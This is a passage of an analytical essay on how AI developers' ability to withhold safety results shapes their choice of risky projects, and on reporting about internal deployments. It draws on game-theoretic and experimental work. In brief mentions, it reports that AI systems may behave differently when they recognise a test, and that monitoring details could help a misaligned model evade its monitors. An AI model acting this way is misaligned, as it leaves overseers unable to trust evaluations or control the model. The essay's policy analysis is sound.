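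If the developer also cares about the true outcome, the threshold rises to 2*c*/(1 − α), as long as that is no more than 100. With α = 0.5 and a cost of 5, the developer hides everything below 20 instead of 10. The threshold rises because a developer that cares less about outsiders' opinions has less reason to pay to improve them. A company could therefore take safety seriously and publish little about it. Outsiders would misjudge such a company if they treated a thin report as proof of indifference.

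### Innocent reasons for silence

An AI developer can have at least four legitimate reasons for publishing nothing about a danger: it did not run the test, the result was inconclusive, the details are hazardous, or the details contain trade secrets. Because each reason is sometimes true, a developer with something to hide can give it as an excuse.

A developer can hide a bad result by claiming it never ran the test, but it can also skip the test on purpose. Escudé studies a sender who privately chooses what to find out before reporting to a receiver. If the sender can prove news better than the receiver expected, in equilibrium the receiver interprets each message in the least favourable way and learns exactly what the sender discovered. This holds even when the sender can prove only some findings. But the sender still influences the receiver by choosing what not to learn. An AI developer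 could truthfully say "We have not tested for this" while having a good idea of what the test would show.

Silence can also hide a bad result when tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test occasionally yields no clear answer. The seller reports a good result but stays silent after a bad or unclear one, so buyers cannot tell which of those occurred and think somewhat better of a bad product than they should. AI tests can be unclear too, as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR published its difficulties, but a developer that had run the same test privately could have said nothing, as could a developer with a clear result it disliked.

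Hazardous detail is different because it is more likely to be a problem when the results are bad. A transcript of a model's answers about biological weapons is fairly safe to publish if the answers are useless, but may be dangerous if they are good. Suppose developers withheld results only for this reason, and only for outcomes in the worse half of the range, with the same probability for each. The average withheld outcome would be 25, even though no developer was trying to protect its reputation. Outsiders can therefore accept that a redaction is justified and still take it as a bad sign. A developer can also give this reason for removing a passage that is merely embarrassing, since readers cannot see what was in it.

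A claim of trade secrecy hides a poor result better, because a developer may be just as keen to protect the method behind an excellent one. Outsiders who hear that a result is commercially sensitive therefore can't conclude much about whether it is good. California requires developers to justify their redactions, which makes a blatant excuse riskier, but readers still have to take much of the justification on trust.

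Several minor reasons for silence can together have a large effect. Suppose for simplicity that none of the four reasons depends on the outcome and that each independently prevents a developer from showing 5% of results. If only one applied, *q1* would be 0.95 and the silence belief would be 18. With all four, *q1* falls to about 0.81 and the silence belief rises to 30. A developer with a result of 25 would therefore publish it if only one reason applied, but hide it if all four did.

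### How people read silence in experiments

All of these calculations assume that outsiders reason correctly about what the developer would hide, but experiments suggest that many people do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game between senders with private information and receivers who had to act on what they were shown, and asked both sides about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, so they were apparently taking advantage of receivers' lack of scepticism.

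The readers who are too trusting need not be a majority to cause trouble. Return to the case in which everyone knows that the developer has evidence and can show it for free. Let a share λ of outsiders take silence at face value and expect 50, while the rest work out that the developer is hiding everything below *t* and expect *t*/2. If the developer cares about the average belief, it is indifferent about showing *t* when

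*t* = 50λ + (1 − λ)*t*/2, which gives *t* = 100λ/(1 + λ).

If one reader in five is trusting, the developer hides everything below 17. If one in two is trusting, it hides everything below 33, the same threshold as when all outsiders are sceptical but *q1* is only 0.75. The sceptics are not fooled, but they don't see the hidden evidence either. They matter more if they have more influence over the developer than other readers do, as a regulator or a large customer might.

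Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when participants did not get repeated feedback, and outsiders seldom get feedback about AI. An experimenter can tell participants after each round what the sender was hiding, but someone who reads a system card may never learn what it left out, or may learn years later and have forgotten the omission. But professional evaluators and regulators know the subject well and may be more suspicious than people in a laboratory game.

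Readers can also make mistakes because system cards cover many risks at once. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders had information about several attributes and chose which to disclose. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious of the undisclosed attributes, particularly if only one was disclosed. Receivers did not, and they failed to see that the choice to show one attribute was connected with the choice to withhold another. If people read system cards the same way, a long and candid chapter on cybersecurity will do little to make them wonder why the chapter on persuasion is missing.

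*When Public Signals Backfire* reports an experiment in which receivers saw a public signal correlated with the sender's private information. As the signal became more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers who saw no disclosure raised their guesses towards the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. This loss of information was greatest when the correlation was intermediate, plausibly because an unrelated signal gives people little reason to change their guesses, while a highly accurate one reveals most of what the sender is hiding.

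A good grade in a public safety index might reduce an AI developer's need to publish its test results. Readers who know that the company scored well last year could be too generous when they guess its result on a test that it omits this year. The experiment did not cover this setting, but safety grades and scores from earlier models do look like intermediate signals. Outsiders can learn something about a new model from them, but not how it did on a particular test.

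Readers can also be too suspicious. Avoyan and Onuchic studied groups of senders who had different interests and decided jointly whether to disclose information. When a group disclosed nothing, receivers were generally more sceptical about the members with more power over the decision, but they were sometimes less sceptical than theory predicted and sometimes more. Outside evaluations of AI can involve such joint decisions. For example, both METR and Anthropic had a say in the published summary of METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5. If no such summary appeared, outsiders might blame the developer when the evaluator had decided that its results were not ready, or excuse the developer when it had blocked publication.

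### Cues in place of evidence

AI companies that withhold evidence can still offer cues of trustworthiness, and Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that they may do better with these cues than with things people can check. Hila starts from the unraveling argument, in which rational consumers assume the worst about a product whose maker is silent about its quality. But an AI company earns money when people use its product, and a chatbot's fluent, confident answers can persuade people to keep using it whether or not the answers are accurate. Users then have to check the answers themselves. Hila expects companies' incentive to rely on such cues to grow as more people use AI.

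Hila's argument is about chatbot answers, and Hila has not tested it experimentally, but a similar substitution could happen in safety reports. A developer might publish a long system card in a careful tone, admit some minor faults and describe its commitment to safety at length, while giving readers little they could verify. That would not change what a fully sceptical reader believes about a missing result, but it could increase λ, the share of readers who see nothing wrong with the omission, which would let the developer omit more.

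Cues would be less of a problem if customers reliably rewarded companies that published better evidence. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that they probably can't, because nobody verifies voluntary disclosures, which therefore earn only limited trust. It also argues that the market rewards companies for releasing products quickly and keeping people engaged. A company that spent months producing stronger evidence could lose customers to a rival that spent the time on its product.

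Hila expects some users to keep checking what AI systems tell them, and thinks such a minority could prevent everyone from drifting into uncritical use. A sceptical minority would do less to make developers publish their results. If nine in ten readers take silence at face value, the developer in the calculation above hides every result below 47, compared with every result below 50 if there are no sceptics.

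## Why control over disclosure favours riskier projects

A developer decides what to build knowing it may later be able to hide a bad result. Ben-Porath and colleagues first analyse this decision when the developer has no challenger.

### A sure 4 or a gamble

The opening example compares a safe project that always yields 4 with a gamble that is equally likely to yield 0 or 6, and so averages 3. The developer cares only about what outsiders believe (α = 0), and outsiders do not see which project it chose.

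Suppose that outsiders expect the safe project. If the developer shows them nothing, they assume it has no evidence and go on believing 4. The developer can exploit this by secretly switching to the gamble. If the outcome is 0, it stays silent and outsiders still believe 4. If the outcome is 6 and the developer can prove it, outsiders believe 6. With *q1* as the probability of having proof, the switch gives the developer an expected payoff of

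(1 − *q1*) × 4 + *q1* × (½ × 4 + ½ × 6) = 4 + *q1*.

That is more than the 4 it would get from the safe project, although the gamble is worse on average.

Outsiders can work this out too, so they will not keep expecting the safe project. When *q1* is no more than ½, in the only equilibrium the developer chooses the gamble and outsiders expect it to. At *q1* = 0.25, for example, the silence belief drops to about 2.6. The developer proves a 6 one time in eight and gets 2.6 the rest of the time, for an average of 3. It would do better if it could commit itself to the safe project, but outsiders would have no reason to believe a mere promise. It also cannot gain by secretly switching back to the safe project, because it could prove its 4 only a quarter of the time and would get 2.6 otherwise, for an average of 2.9.

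When *q1* is above ½, the developer randomises between the projects. A company is unlikely to toss a coin over what to build, but one can read the mixture as outsiders' uncertainty about which project it chose. Solving the example for different values of *q1* gives:

| Evidence probability (*q1*) | Silence belief (*x̂*) | Chance of the safe project | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 0% | 3 |
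| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 80% | 3.8 |

The developer gains from secretly switching to the gamble because it controls the evidence. If outsiders saw the outcome with probability *q1* whether it was good or bad, they would see 0s as often as 6s after a switch. The developer's payoff from switching would then be 4 − *q1* instead of 4 + *q1*, and it would stay with the safe project.

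In the model, the developer's gamble hurts the developer, because outsiders correctly foresee it and think less of the developer. The experiments on silence make it doubtful that real readers would do this. Suppose that *q1* = 0.5 and that some outsiders always assume the safe project and read nothing into silence. Those outsiders' beliefs average 4.5, while the sceptics' average 3. If more than two-thirds of outsiders are trusting, the average belief is above 4, so the developer does better than if it had been able to commit to the safe project. It then has no reason to want such a commitment, and the gamble harms the trusting outsiders instead.

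### Why the payoff rewards spread

For any project and any α, the developer's expected payoff without a challenger is

αE(*x*) + (1 − α)[(1 − *q1*)*x̂* + *q1* E max(*x*, *x̂*)].

E is the average over the project's possible outcomes, and max(*x*, *x̂*) is the larger of the outcome *x* and the silence belief *x̂*. A developer with evidence gets the larger value because it can either show *x* or stay silent and leave outsiders believing *x̂*.

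A developer's choice of whether to disclose a result works like an option to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder gains if the share price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls, so the option is worth more when the price varies more. Similarly, making a hidden bad outcome worse does not lower outsiders' assessment of the project, but making a good outcome better raises it whenever the developer can prove the outcome.

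A step in Ben-Porath and colleagues' proof makes the incentive easier to measure. E max(*x*, *x̂*) equals E(*x*) plus the average amount by which the outcome falls short of *x̂*. For the gamble with *x̂* = 4, the average shortfall is 2, so E max(*x*, *x̂*) is 3 + 2 = 5. Leaving out the part of the payoff that is the same for every project, the developer therefore maximises

[α + (1 − α)*q1*] × (average outcome) + (1 − α)*q1* × (average shortfall below *x̂*).

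The developer benefits from a larger average shortfall even if the average outcome stays the same. With α = 0.25 and *q1* = 1/3, the weights on average outcome and average shortfall are 0.5 and 0.25, so the developer would give up as much as half a point of average outcome for an extra point of average shortfall. It would give up a whole point with α = 0, and nothing with α = 1 or no chance of evidence.

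### When the developer always prefers the riskier project

The main result, Theorem 1, says when this preference rules out a less risky project altogether. It requires four conditions:

- There is no challenger.
- The developer cares at least somewhat about what outsiders believe (α < 1).
- The developer may or may not have evidence (*q1* is strictly between 0 and 1).
- All the feasible projects have the same worst and best possible outcomes.

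Ben-Porath and colleagues call project F "strongly riskier" than project G if the two have the same average outcome but F has a larger average shortfall at every threshold between the worst and best outcomes. Under the four conditions, when both projects are available, the developer never chooses G in any equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. If the developer were willing to choose G, its payoff from G would have to be at least as high as its payoff from F. Their average outcomes are equal, so the payoffs can differ only through the average shortfalls below the silence belief *x̂*. This belief must lie strictly between the worst and best outcomes, and F has the larger shortfall everywhere in that range. F therefore gives the higher payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the developer would choose G.

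The condition on worst and best outcomes keeps the silence belief in the range where the projects differ. Without it, F and G might differ only in outcomes above *x̂*. The developer would disclose all of those whenever it could, so it would not benefit from the extra spread.

Because the developer strictly prefers F, it will still choose F if G becomes slightly better. Suppose a bold training plan yields 0, 4 or 8 with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, for an average of 4. A cautious plan yields 0, 4.4 or 8 with chances of 10%, 80% and 10%, for an average of 4.32. With α = 0.25 and *q1* = 1/3, the silence belief is about 3.5 if outsiders expect the bold plan. The bold plan's average shortfall is then about 0.7 larger, which benefits the developer as much as a 0.35 increase in the average outcome would. This is more than the 0.32 difference between the two averages, so the developer chooses the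 bold plan in equilibrium, and no other equilibrium exists.

The temptation can be much stronger if the developer cares only about beliefs. When α = 0 and outsiders expect a project with a sure outcome, any chance of a better outcome is enough to make the developer switch. It would leave a sure 4 for a project with one chance in a million of yielding 5 and otherwise nothing. But it would not stay with that project. Once outsiders expected it, they would assume that a silent developer had almost nothing, and the developer would want to go back to the sure 4, which it could sometimes prove.

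Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the theorem also holds when everyone knows the developer has evidence but publishing it is costly, provided the cost is small enough.

### How bad the result can be

Theorem 2 limits the damage. Let U_FB be the average outcome of the first-best project. If no outcome can be below zero, the developer's equilibrium payoff is at least R × U_FB, where

R = [α + (1 − α)*q1*] / [α + (1 − α)*q1*(2 − *q1*)].

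In equilibrium, the developer's payoff equals the average outcome of what it chooses, so R is also a lower bound on how good its choices are. The formula does not apply when α and *q1* are both zero, because the developer then cannot affect its payoff.

When α = 0, the floor is at least one half. The reasoning is short if the developer always chooses the same project, F, over the first-best project, G. The developer prefers F, so E max(*x*, *x̂*) is at least as large under F as under G, and under G it is at least G's average. Under F it is at most F's average plus *x̂*, because no outcome is negative. And *x̂* is at most F's average, because silence is never good news. F's average is therefore at least half of G's.

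An extreme example comes close to this limit. Suppose α = 0 and *q1* = 0.01, and the developer chooses between a sure 1.98 and a project with a 1% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. There is an equilibrium in which it chooses the long shot, which averages 1. Outsiders who see no evidence expect 0.99, so the developer loses little by staying silent, as it usually does, and it gets 100 in the rare case that the project succeeds and it can prove it.

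The table gives the floor for several values of α and *q1*.

| Evidence probability (*q1*) | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For α between 0 and 1, the floor is lowest at *q1* = √α/(1 + √α), where it equals (1 + √α)/2. With α = 0.25, the worst case is at *q1* = 1/3 and R is 0.75, so the developer could lose up to a quarter of the first-best outcome.

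If α is above zero, the floor is 1 both when the developer never has evidence and when it always does. A developer that never has evidence cannot influence what outsiders believe, so it might as well choose the project with the best average. One that always has evidence cannot hide anything, because the unraveling argument applies. Partial verifiability can therefore be worse than no verifiable evidence.

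The same thing can happen with the sure 4 and the gamble. Suppose α is 0.05. With no chance of evidence, the developer chooses the safe project, because its choice affects only the small part of its payoff that depends on the truth. At *q1* = 0.25 it chooses the gamble, and at *q1* = 1 it chooses the safe project again. A modest improvement in what developers can prove could therefore lead them to choose worse projects if they can still hide bad results.

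But R is only a lower bound, for the worst set of projects the developer could face. In the original example at *q1* = 0.25, the developer gets 3 out of a possible 4, or 75%, while the lower bound is 57%. With other projects, it might lose nothing. Nobody knows which alternatives an AI developer considers, so nobody can use R to predict how much worse its choices are.

A higher α always raises the floor, R, but it can also lower the payoff the developer actually gets, as an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues shows. Three projects average 748, 738 and 729, and in one equilibrium the developer randomises between the best two. A higher α makes the best project more attractive, so to keep the developer indifferent, staying silent must become less rewarding. This requires outsiders to think the best project *less* likely, so the developer must choose it less often. The loss is small here,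 since even the worst project is within 3% of the best, but making a developer care more about the truth does not always improve its choices.

### When the worst outcome is a disaster

The assumption that no outcome is below zero is harmless for a product that might fail to sell but not for a system that might kill people. If the lowest possible outcome is some other number, Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the floor becomes

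R × U_FB + (1 − R) × (lowest outcome).

With R = 0.75, a first-best average of 4 and a lowest outcome of −96, the floor is 3 − 24 = −21, so the developer might choose a project that does harm on average even though a good one is available. The floor falls without limit as the lowest outcome gets worse, so a guarantee of three-quarters of the first-best offers little reassurance about catastrophes.

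The project that comes closest to this floor almost always yields the worst outcome and very occasionally a huge success. People who worry about AI usually have the opposite pattern in mind, where a system will probably work well but could cause a disaster. A developer in the model can favour that kind of project too. Suppose a safe project yields 4 for certain, while a bolder one yields 5, or −96 if there is a disaster. The bolder project has the better average only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%. But with α = 0.25 and *q1* = 1/3, a developer that outsiders expect to choose the safe project would switch to the bolder one at any chance below about 2%. At 1.5%, it also chooses the bolder project in equilibrium, although this lowers the average outcome from 4 to about 3.5.

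In this calculation, the developer bears a quarter of the full −96. In reality, a company's losses are limited, and a disaster may harm people who never dealt with the company. Suppose instead that the developer can lose at most 10 in a disaster, while outsiders still judge it by the full harm. The table shows the highest chance of disaster at which the developer would still want to switch secretly from the safe project.

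| | Developer bears the whole loss | Developer's loss stops at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see any evidence that exists | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Developer can hide evidence | 2.0% | 12.5% |

Concealment and a cap on the developer's own loss are much worse together than separately. Outsiders who see the evidence fear the full harm, and this restrains even a developer with little of its own at stake. If the developer can hide the evidence, only its own small loss restrains it. The capped loss is an addition to the model, and the numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that concealment matters most for harms that fall mainly on others.

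Outsiders in the model protect themselves by adjusting their beliefs, as when an investor who suspects a gamble pays less for shares. A bystander whom an AI system might harm has no such price to adjust, so being right about the danger does not protect them.

### How well AI developers fit the model

The result depends on outsiders not seeing which project the developer chose. If they could see it, they would expect 4 from the sure project, even without evidence of the outcome, and 3 from the gamble. A developer that cared only about their beliefs would then choose the sure 4.

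Frontier developers do hide much of this choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know especially little about models that companies use only internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own research, with limited outside oversight. They want developers to disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. In the theoretical model, information about uses and safeguards would reveal part of the project itself, which could help even if outsiders learned nothing about how the project turned out.

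In the model, the developer also has only one project. Real developers release many AI systems, and if a developer takes a hidden gamble on one, outsiders may trust its silence less on later ones. That would weaken the temptation to gamble, provided that outsiders eventually find out.

A more serious mismatch is that the developer in the model cannot act on what it learns. Once it has chosen the gamble, it gets 0 or 6 and can only decide what to show. An AI developer that finds a dangerous flaw can fix the system, add safeguards or cancel the release. If it reliably does so, a wide spread of outcomes is less worrying and may even be desirable, because the developer can try several bold ideas and release only those that turn out well. The model fits better when the harm comes from internal use or from a release that the developer feels unable to delay, or when the developer learns of the flaw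 only after the system is in use.

It is harder to judge how much weight an AI developer puts on the true outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues discuss an entrepreneur who may need to sell part of a project to a venture capitalist before its outcome is known. If the entrepreneur sells three-quarters of the project at a price equal to the buyers' belief, α, the weight on the true outcome, is 0.25. AI developers that raise money between releases are in a similar position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the "AI narrative". That suggests a lot of money depends on beliefs about AI, but it does not give α for any particular company.

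A developer could have a low α even if its managers are not selfish. In one interpretation of the model, a manager faithfully serves ordinary shareholders, some of whom will have to sell before the outcome is known. Those shareholders benefit from a high early price, so the manager has the same incentive to gamble. Tying the manager's pay to the final outcome would remove this incentive, but Ben-Porath and colleagues see practical obstacles. Managers need some pay in the meantime, and a company can hardly make them repay it if the project later fails. Shareholders who want to sell early would also have reason to renegotiate the contract once there was good news to publish.

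Noise in safety evaluations could remove the incentive to gamble. If outsiders are certain that a project yields 2, they will attribute any other signal to noise, so the developer gains nothing by secretly switching to a gamble. This matters little for AI, since no plausible AI project has only one possible outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues also describe a form of noise that changes none of their results, in which the final outcome equals what the evidence showed plus unpredictable luck that averages zero. Outsiders who see evidence of a 6 should then still expect a 6.

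An AI evaluation could therefore forecast imperfectly and still fit the model, as long as its result was the best available estimate whichever project the developer had chosen. Current evaluations may not meet that standard, particularly if AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test. Outsiders who know this will respond less to a good result, so the developer gains less from having one to show. If outsiders ignored evaluations completely, the developer would in effect have no evidence to disclose, and control over disclosure would give it no reason to prefer the riskier project. The incentive to take risk is thus likely to be strongest when outsiders find the results convincing.

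### What competition adds

AI developers also have reasons to take risks that have nothing to do with hiding results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

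Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the level of enmity. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI will now be slightly more dangerous. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

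In this model, the danger comes from the prize for finishing first, and no team hides a result from the public. Risk-taking by AI companies is therefore not in itself evidence that control over disclosure caused it. Extending the example of the sure 4 and the gamble shows why honest disclosure might not be enough to prevent risk-taking. Suppose that all customers go to whichever developer they think is best, and they already believe a rival is worth 5. A developer with a sure 4 can never win them. With the gamble, it wins them whenever the outcome is 6 and it can prove it, which has probability *q1*/2. A law forcing it to publish every result it has would not change that probability.

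Armstrong and colleagues also find that more information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety. This finding concerns rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities, so it is not an argument against telling the public about safety failures, although one system card can contain both kinds of information.

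Other models reach more favourable conclusions about openness between rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can restrain themselves because each expects the other to respond to what it does. Restraint is harder to sustain if capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues do not give their teams a chance to respond. Frontier companies watch each other over many releases, so the model with responses seems closer to their situation. Its conclusion depends on how dangerous the firms believe racing to be, though, and if they think the danger is low, they race regardless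 of what they can see of each other's capabilities.

Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. In the paper's example, three racing companies that don't share take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's scenario and stresses that the numbers are not estimates. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, so they would get less of the benefit.

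Researchers agree less on whether fear of a shared disaster slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation, so both race however bad it would be. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Much depends on whether a company makes disaster less likely by slowing down. It gains nothing by holding back if its rival would cause the same disaster anyway, but when the danger comes from whoever is in the lead, the leader can reduce it by pausing.

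Even firms that restrain themselves may do so less than society would want. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Gan's common rule also leaves out losses to anyone other than the companies. A developer that counted only its own losses would also have a low α for harms to the public, so racing and concealment could reinforce each other.

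### Formal models of AI developers

No published model seems to cover an AI developer that secretly chooses how risky a project to pursue and then decides what to show the public. The mathematics portal MaRDI lists 20 works that cite Ben-Porath and colleagues, mostly on economic theory, with titles such as *Project screening with tiered evaluation*. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models AI companies, but it examines how competition and bargaining between a model provider and the firms that use its model affect spending on safety.

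The closest match is *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, in which two competing AI companies each have private evidence about an approaching danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A company may fear losing its place in the race so much that it does not act even on a compelling warning. Each company would also benefit if the other slowed down, so it has an incentive to show only the most alarming evidence. A rival that suspects this will discount the warning unless it can come close to verifying the evidence itself.

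Like *Disclosure and Choice*, this model combines a choice of project with selective disclosure, but the incentive to hide results is reversed. A developer that wants the public or its investors to see its system as safe hides bad news, whereas one trying to slow a rival wants the danger to look serious and so may hide reassuring news. A company could have both motives at once, and outsiders would then need to know whom it was trying to persuade to tell which results were likely to be missing.

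## Choosing projects and tests that produce good evidence

A developer that controls the evidence may care about how often a project yields proof, as well as how widely its outcomes are spread. Ben-Porath and colleagues study this by giving each project its own probability of producing evidence, again with no challenger.

### Projects that are easier to prove

Suppose two projects each yield 0 or 6 with equal chances, but the developer gets evidence of the outcome with probability 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Outsiders who see no evidence expect 2. Proof of a 6 raises their belief by 4, and the developer never shows a 0, so having evidence is worth 2 points on average. A developer that cares only about beliefs therefore gets 2.5 from the first project and 3.5 from the second. More generally, if two projects have the same uncertain outcomes but different evidence probabilities,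 a developer with α below 1 never chooses the one with the lower probability (Theorem 6).

This preference does no harm when the projects are equally good, but the project that is easier to prove may be worse. Suppose α = 0.25. One project yields a sure 4 that the developer can never prove. The other yields 0 or 2.4 with equal chances, and the developer can always prove the result. If outsiders expect the second project, they take silence to mean 0. If the developer secretly switched to the first project, it could not prove the 4, so outsiders would assume the result was 0 and the developer's payoff would be 0.25 × 4 = 1. The developer does better by staying with the worse project, where its average payoff is 1.2.

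The developer is trapped here by what outsiders expect. If outsiders expected it to choose the project with a sure 4, they would still believe 4 when they saw nothing. Switching to the other project would then get the developer only 3.3, so it would not switch. The same developer with the same two projects can therefore end up with either 4 or 1.2.

Theorem 7 shows that the developer's payoff is always at least α times the first-best average, and that it falls that low for some sets of projects. A developer that cares only about beliefs is not guaranteed any positive share of the first-best, whereas Theorem 2 guaranteed it half when all projects were equally easy to prove.

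An AI developer might have to choose between spending its safety budget on a filter and spending it on a new training method. It can count the harmful requests that the filter blocks, but it may have no way to show that the training method made a model less likely to deceive people. If outsiders give credit only for what they see, the developer could fund the filter even when the training method would do more good.

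Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider a developer that can choose how likely it is to have evidence. If raising that probability cost nothing, the developer would make sure it always had evidence, even if nobody could observe that choice, because it could still decide later whether to disclose. They leave open what happens when evidence is costly and outsiders cannot observe the effort to obtain it, which is the usual situation with safety evaluations.

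### Wanting proof, or wanting doubt

*Preference for Verifiability* (Rommeswinkel, 2026) starts from a different motive. A firm wants to cut carbon emissions, but nobody will ever observe exactly how much it cut. The table shows the reduction in megatons from each of the firm's three options under three possible circumstances.

| Option | Certificates plentiful, but other buyers shift to dirtier power | Certificates plentiful, no such shift | Certificates scarce |
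|---|---|---|---|
| Plant trees | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Buy renewable energy certificates | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Improve efficiency | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If certificates were plentiful, the firm can prove it, but it can never prove whether other buyers shifted. A firm with what Rommeswinkel calls certification utility values each option by the worst outcome consistent with its best proof. Suppose the three circumstances have chances of 30%, 50% and 20%. Buying certificates then cuts 70 megatons on average and planting trees cuts 58. But the firm can prove a cut of only 60 from certificates when they are plentiful, which has an 80% chance, and only 10 otherwise, so it values them at 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50. It values trees at the full 58 and plants them, even though certificates would cut 12 megatons more on average.

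A firm with obfuscation utility instead points to the best outcome that nobody can rule out. If the chances change to 75%, 5% and 20%, trees are better on average, by 58 to 52. This firm still buys certificates, because it can always say that the cut might have been 100.

Both kinds of firm can do worse as more becomes provable, as long as some things remain unprovable. Suppose a developer with certification utility chooses between two safeguards. In three circumstances with chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, the first safeguard prevents 30, 100 and 40 units of harm, and the second prevents 40, 40 and 20. If the developer can prove nothing about the circumstances, it compares the worst cases, 30 and 20, and chooses the first, which prevents 60 units on average. If it can prove when the third circumstance has not occurred, the first safeguard is still worth 30 to it, but the second is now worth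 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36. The developer then switches to the second, and the average harm prevented falls from 60 units to 36.

Rommeswinkel's certifying firm avoids uncertainty that it cannot resolve with proof, while the developer in Ben-Porath and colleagues' *Disclosure and Choice* seeks out risk. They behave differently because outsiders treat missing evidence differently in the two models. In *Disclosure and Choice*, outsiders assume that a silent developer got the average outcome of all the developers that might be silent, so a developer can benefit from hiding a bad outcome. Rommeswinkel's stakeholders demand proof and assume the worst case without it. If investors behave more like the outsiders in *Disclosure and Choice* and cautious regulators more like Rommeswinkel's stakeholders, as they may, an AI developer would have incentives both to take risks and to avoid uncertainty it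 cannot resolve.

### Public release and internal use

Releasing a model produces plenty of evidence about it, since customers use it and outsiders test it, whereas only the company can see most of the evidence about a model it keeps internal. Theorem 6 would therefore imply that developers prefer release if everything else were equal.

Everything else is rarely equal. A model that speeds up a company's research benefits the company whatever outsiders believe, and release also gives critics a chance to find faults. Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, in which case they have no reason to think worse of a developer that says nothing about it. Developers also often release a model and use it internally. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other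 models, even if customers can use it too.

We may learn more from the theorems about what a developer will do once it has to report on internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose questions for it to answer, and some of the answers would be much more verifiable than others.

| Subject | Example of a question | What a check would take |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model score on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research? | Access to the model and enough computing power |
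| Use | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Internal records |
| Safeguards | Did testers try to make the model fool its monitors consistently? | The test records, or access to the model and the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses does the developer prohibit? | The written rules, plus logs to show that staff follow them |

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting the benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They think this would add little burden because developers already report such scores when they release models. Human review is harder to verify but is arguably a better indicator of the danger, since a very capable model that people watch closely may be safer than a weaker one that nobody watches. If developers could prove only the scores, they would have more reason to improve the scores than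 the human review.

Developers have reasons to resist the proposal. Figures on computing power could reveal their research strategy, and a visible shift towards internal use might push rivals to speed up. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would address most of these concerns by publishing summaries and sharing the details confidentially with auditors or regulators, sometimes after a short delay.

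They concede that a developer might still fear embarrassment, since a regulator might dislike what it learned, but argue that finding a worrying practice early is in the developer's own interest. That is true of a developer that expects to bear the cost of a later accident, but much less so of one with a low α, the kind outsiders have most reason to worry about. California and the European Union already ask for some information on internal use, but according to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies which facts developers should disclose or make public.

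### Success on the harder issue

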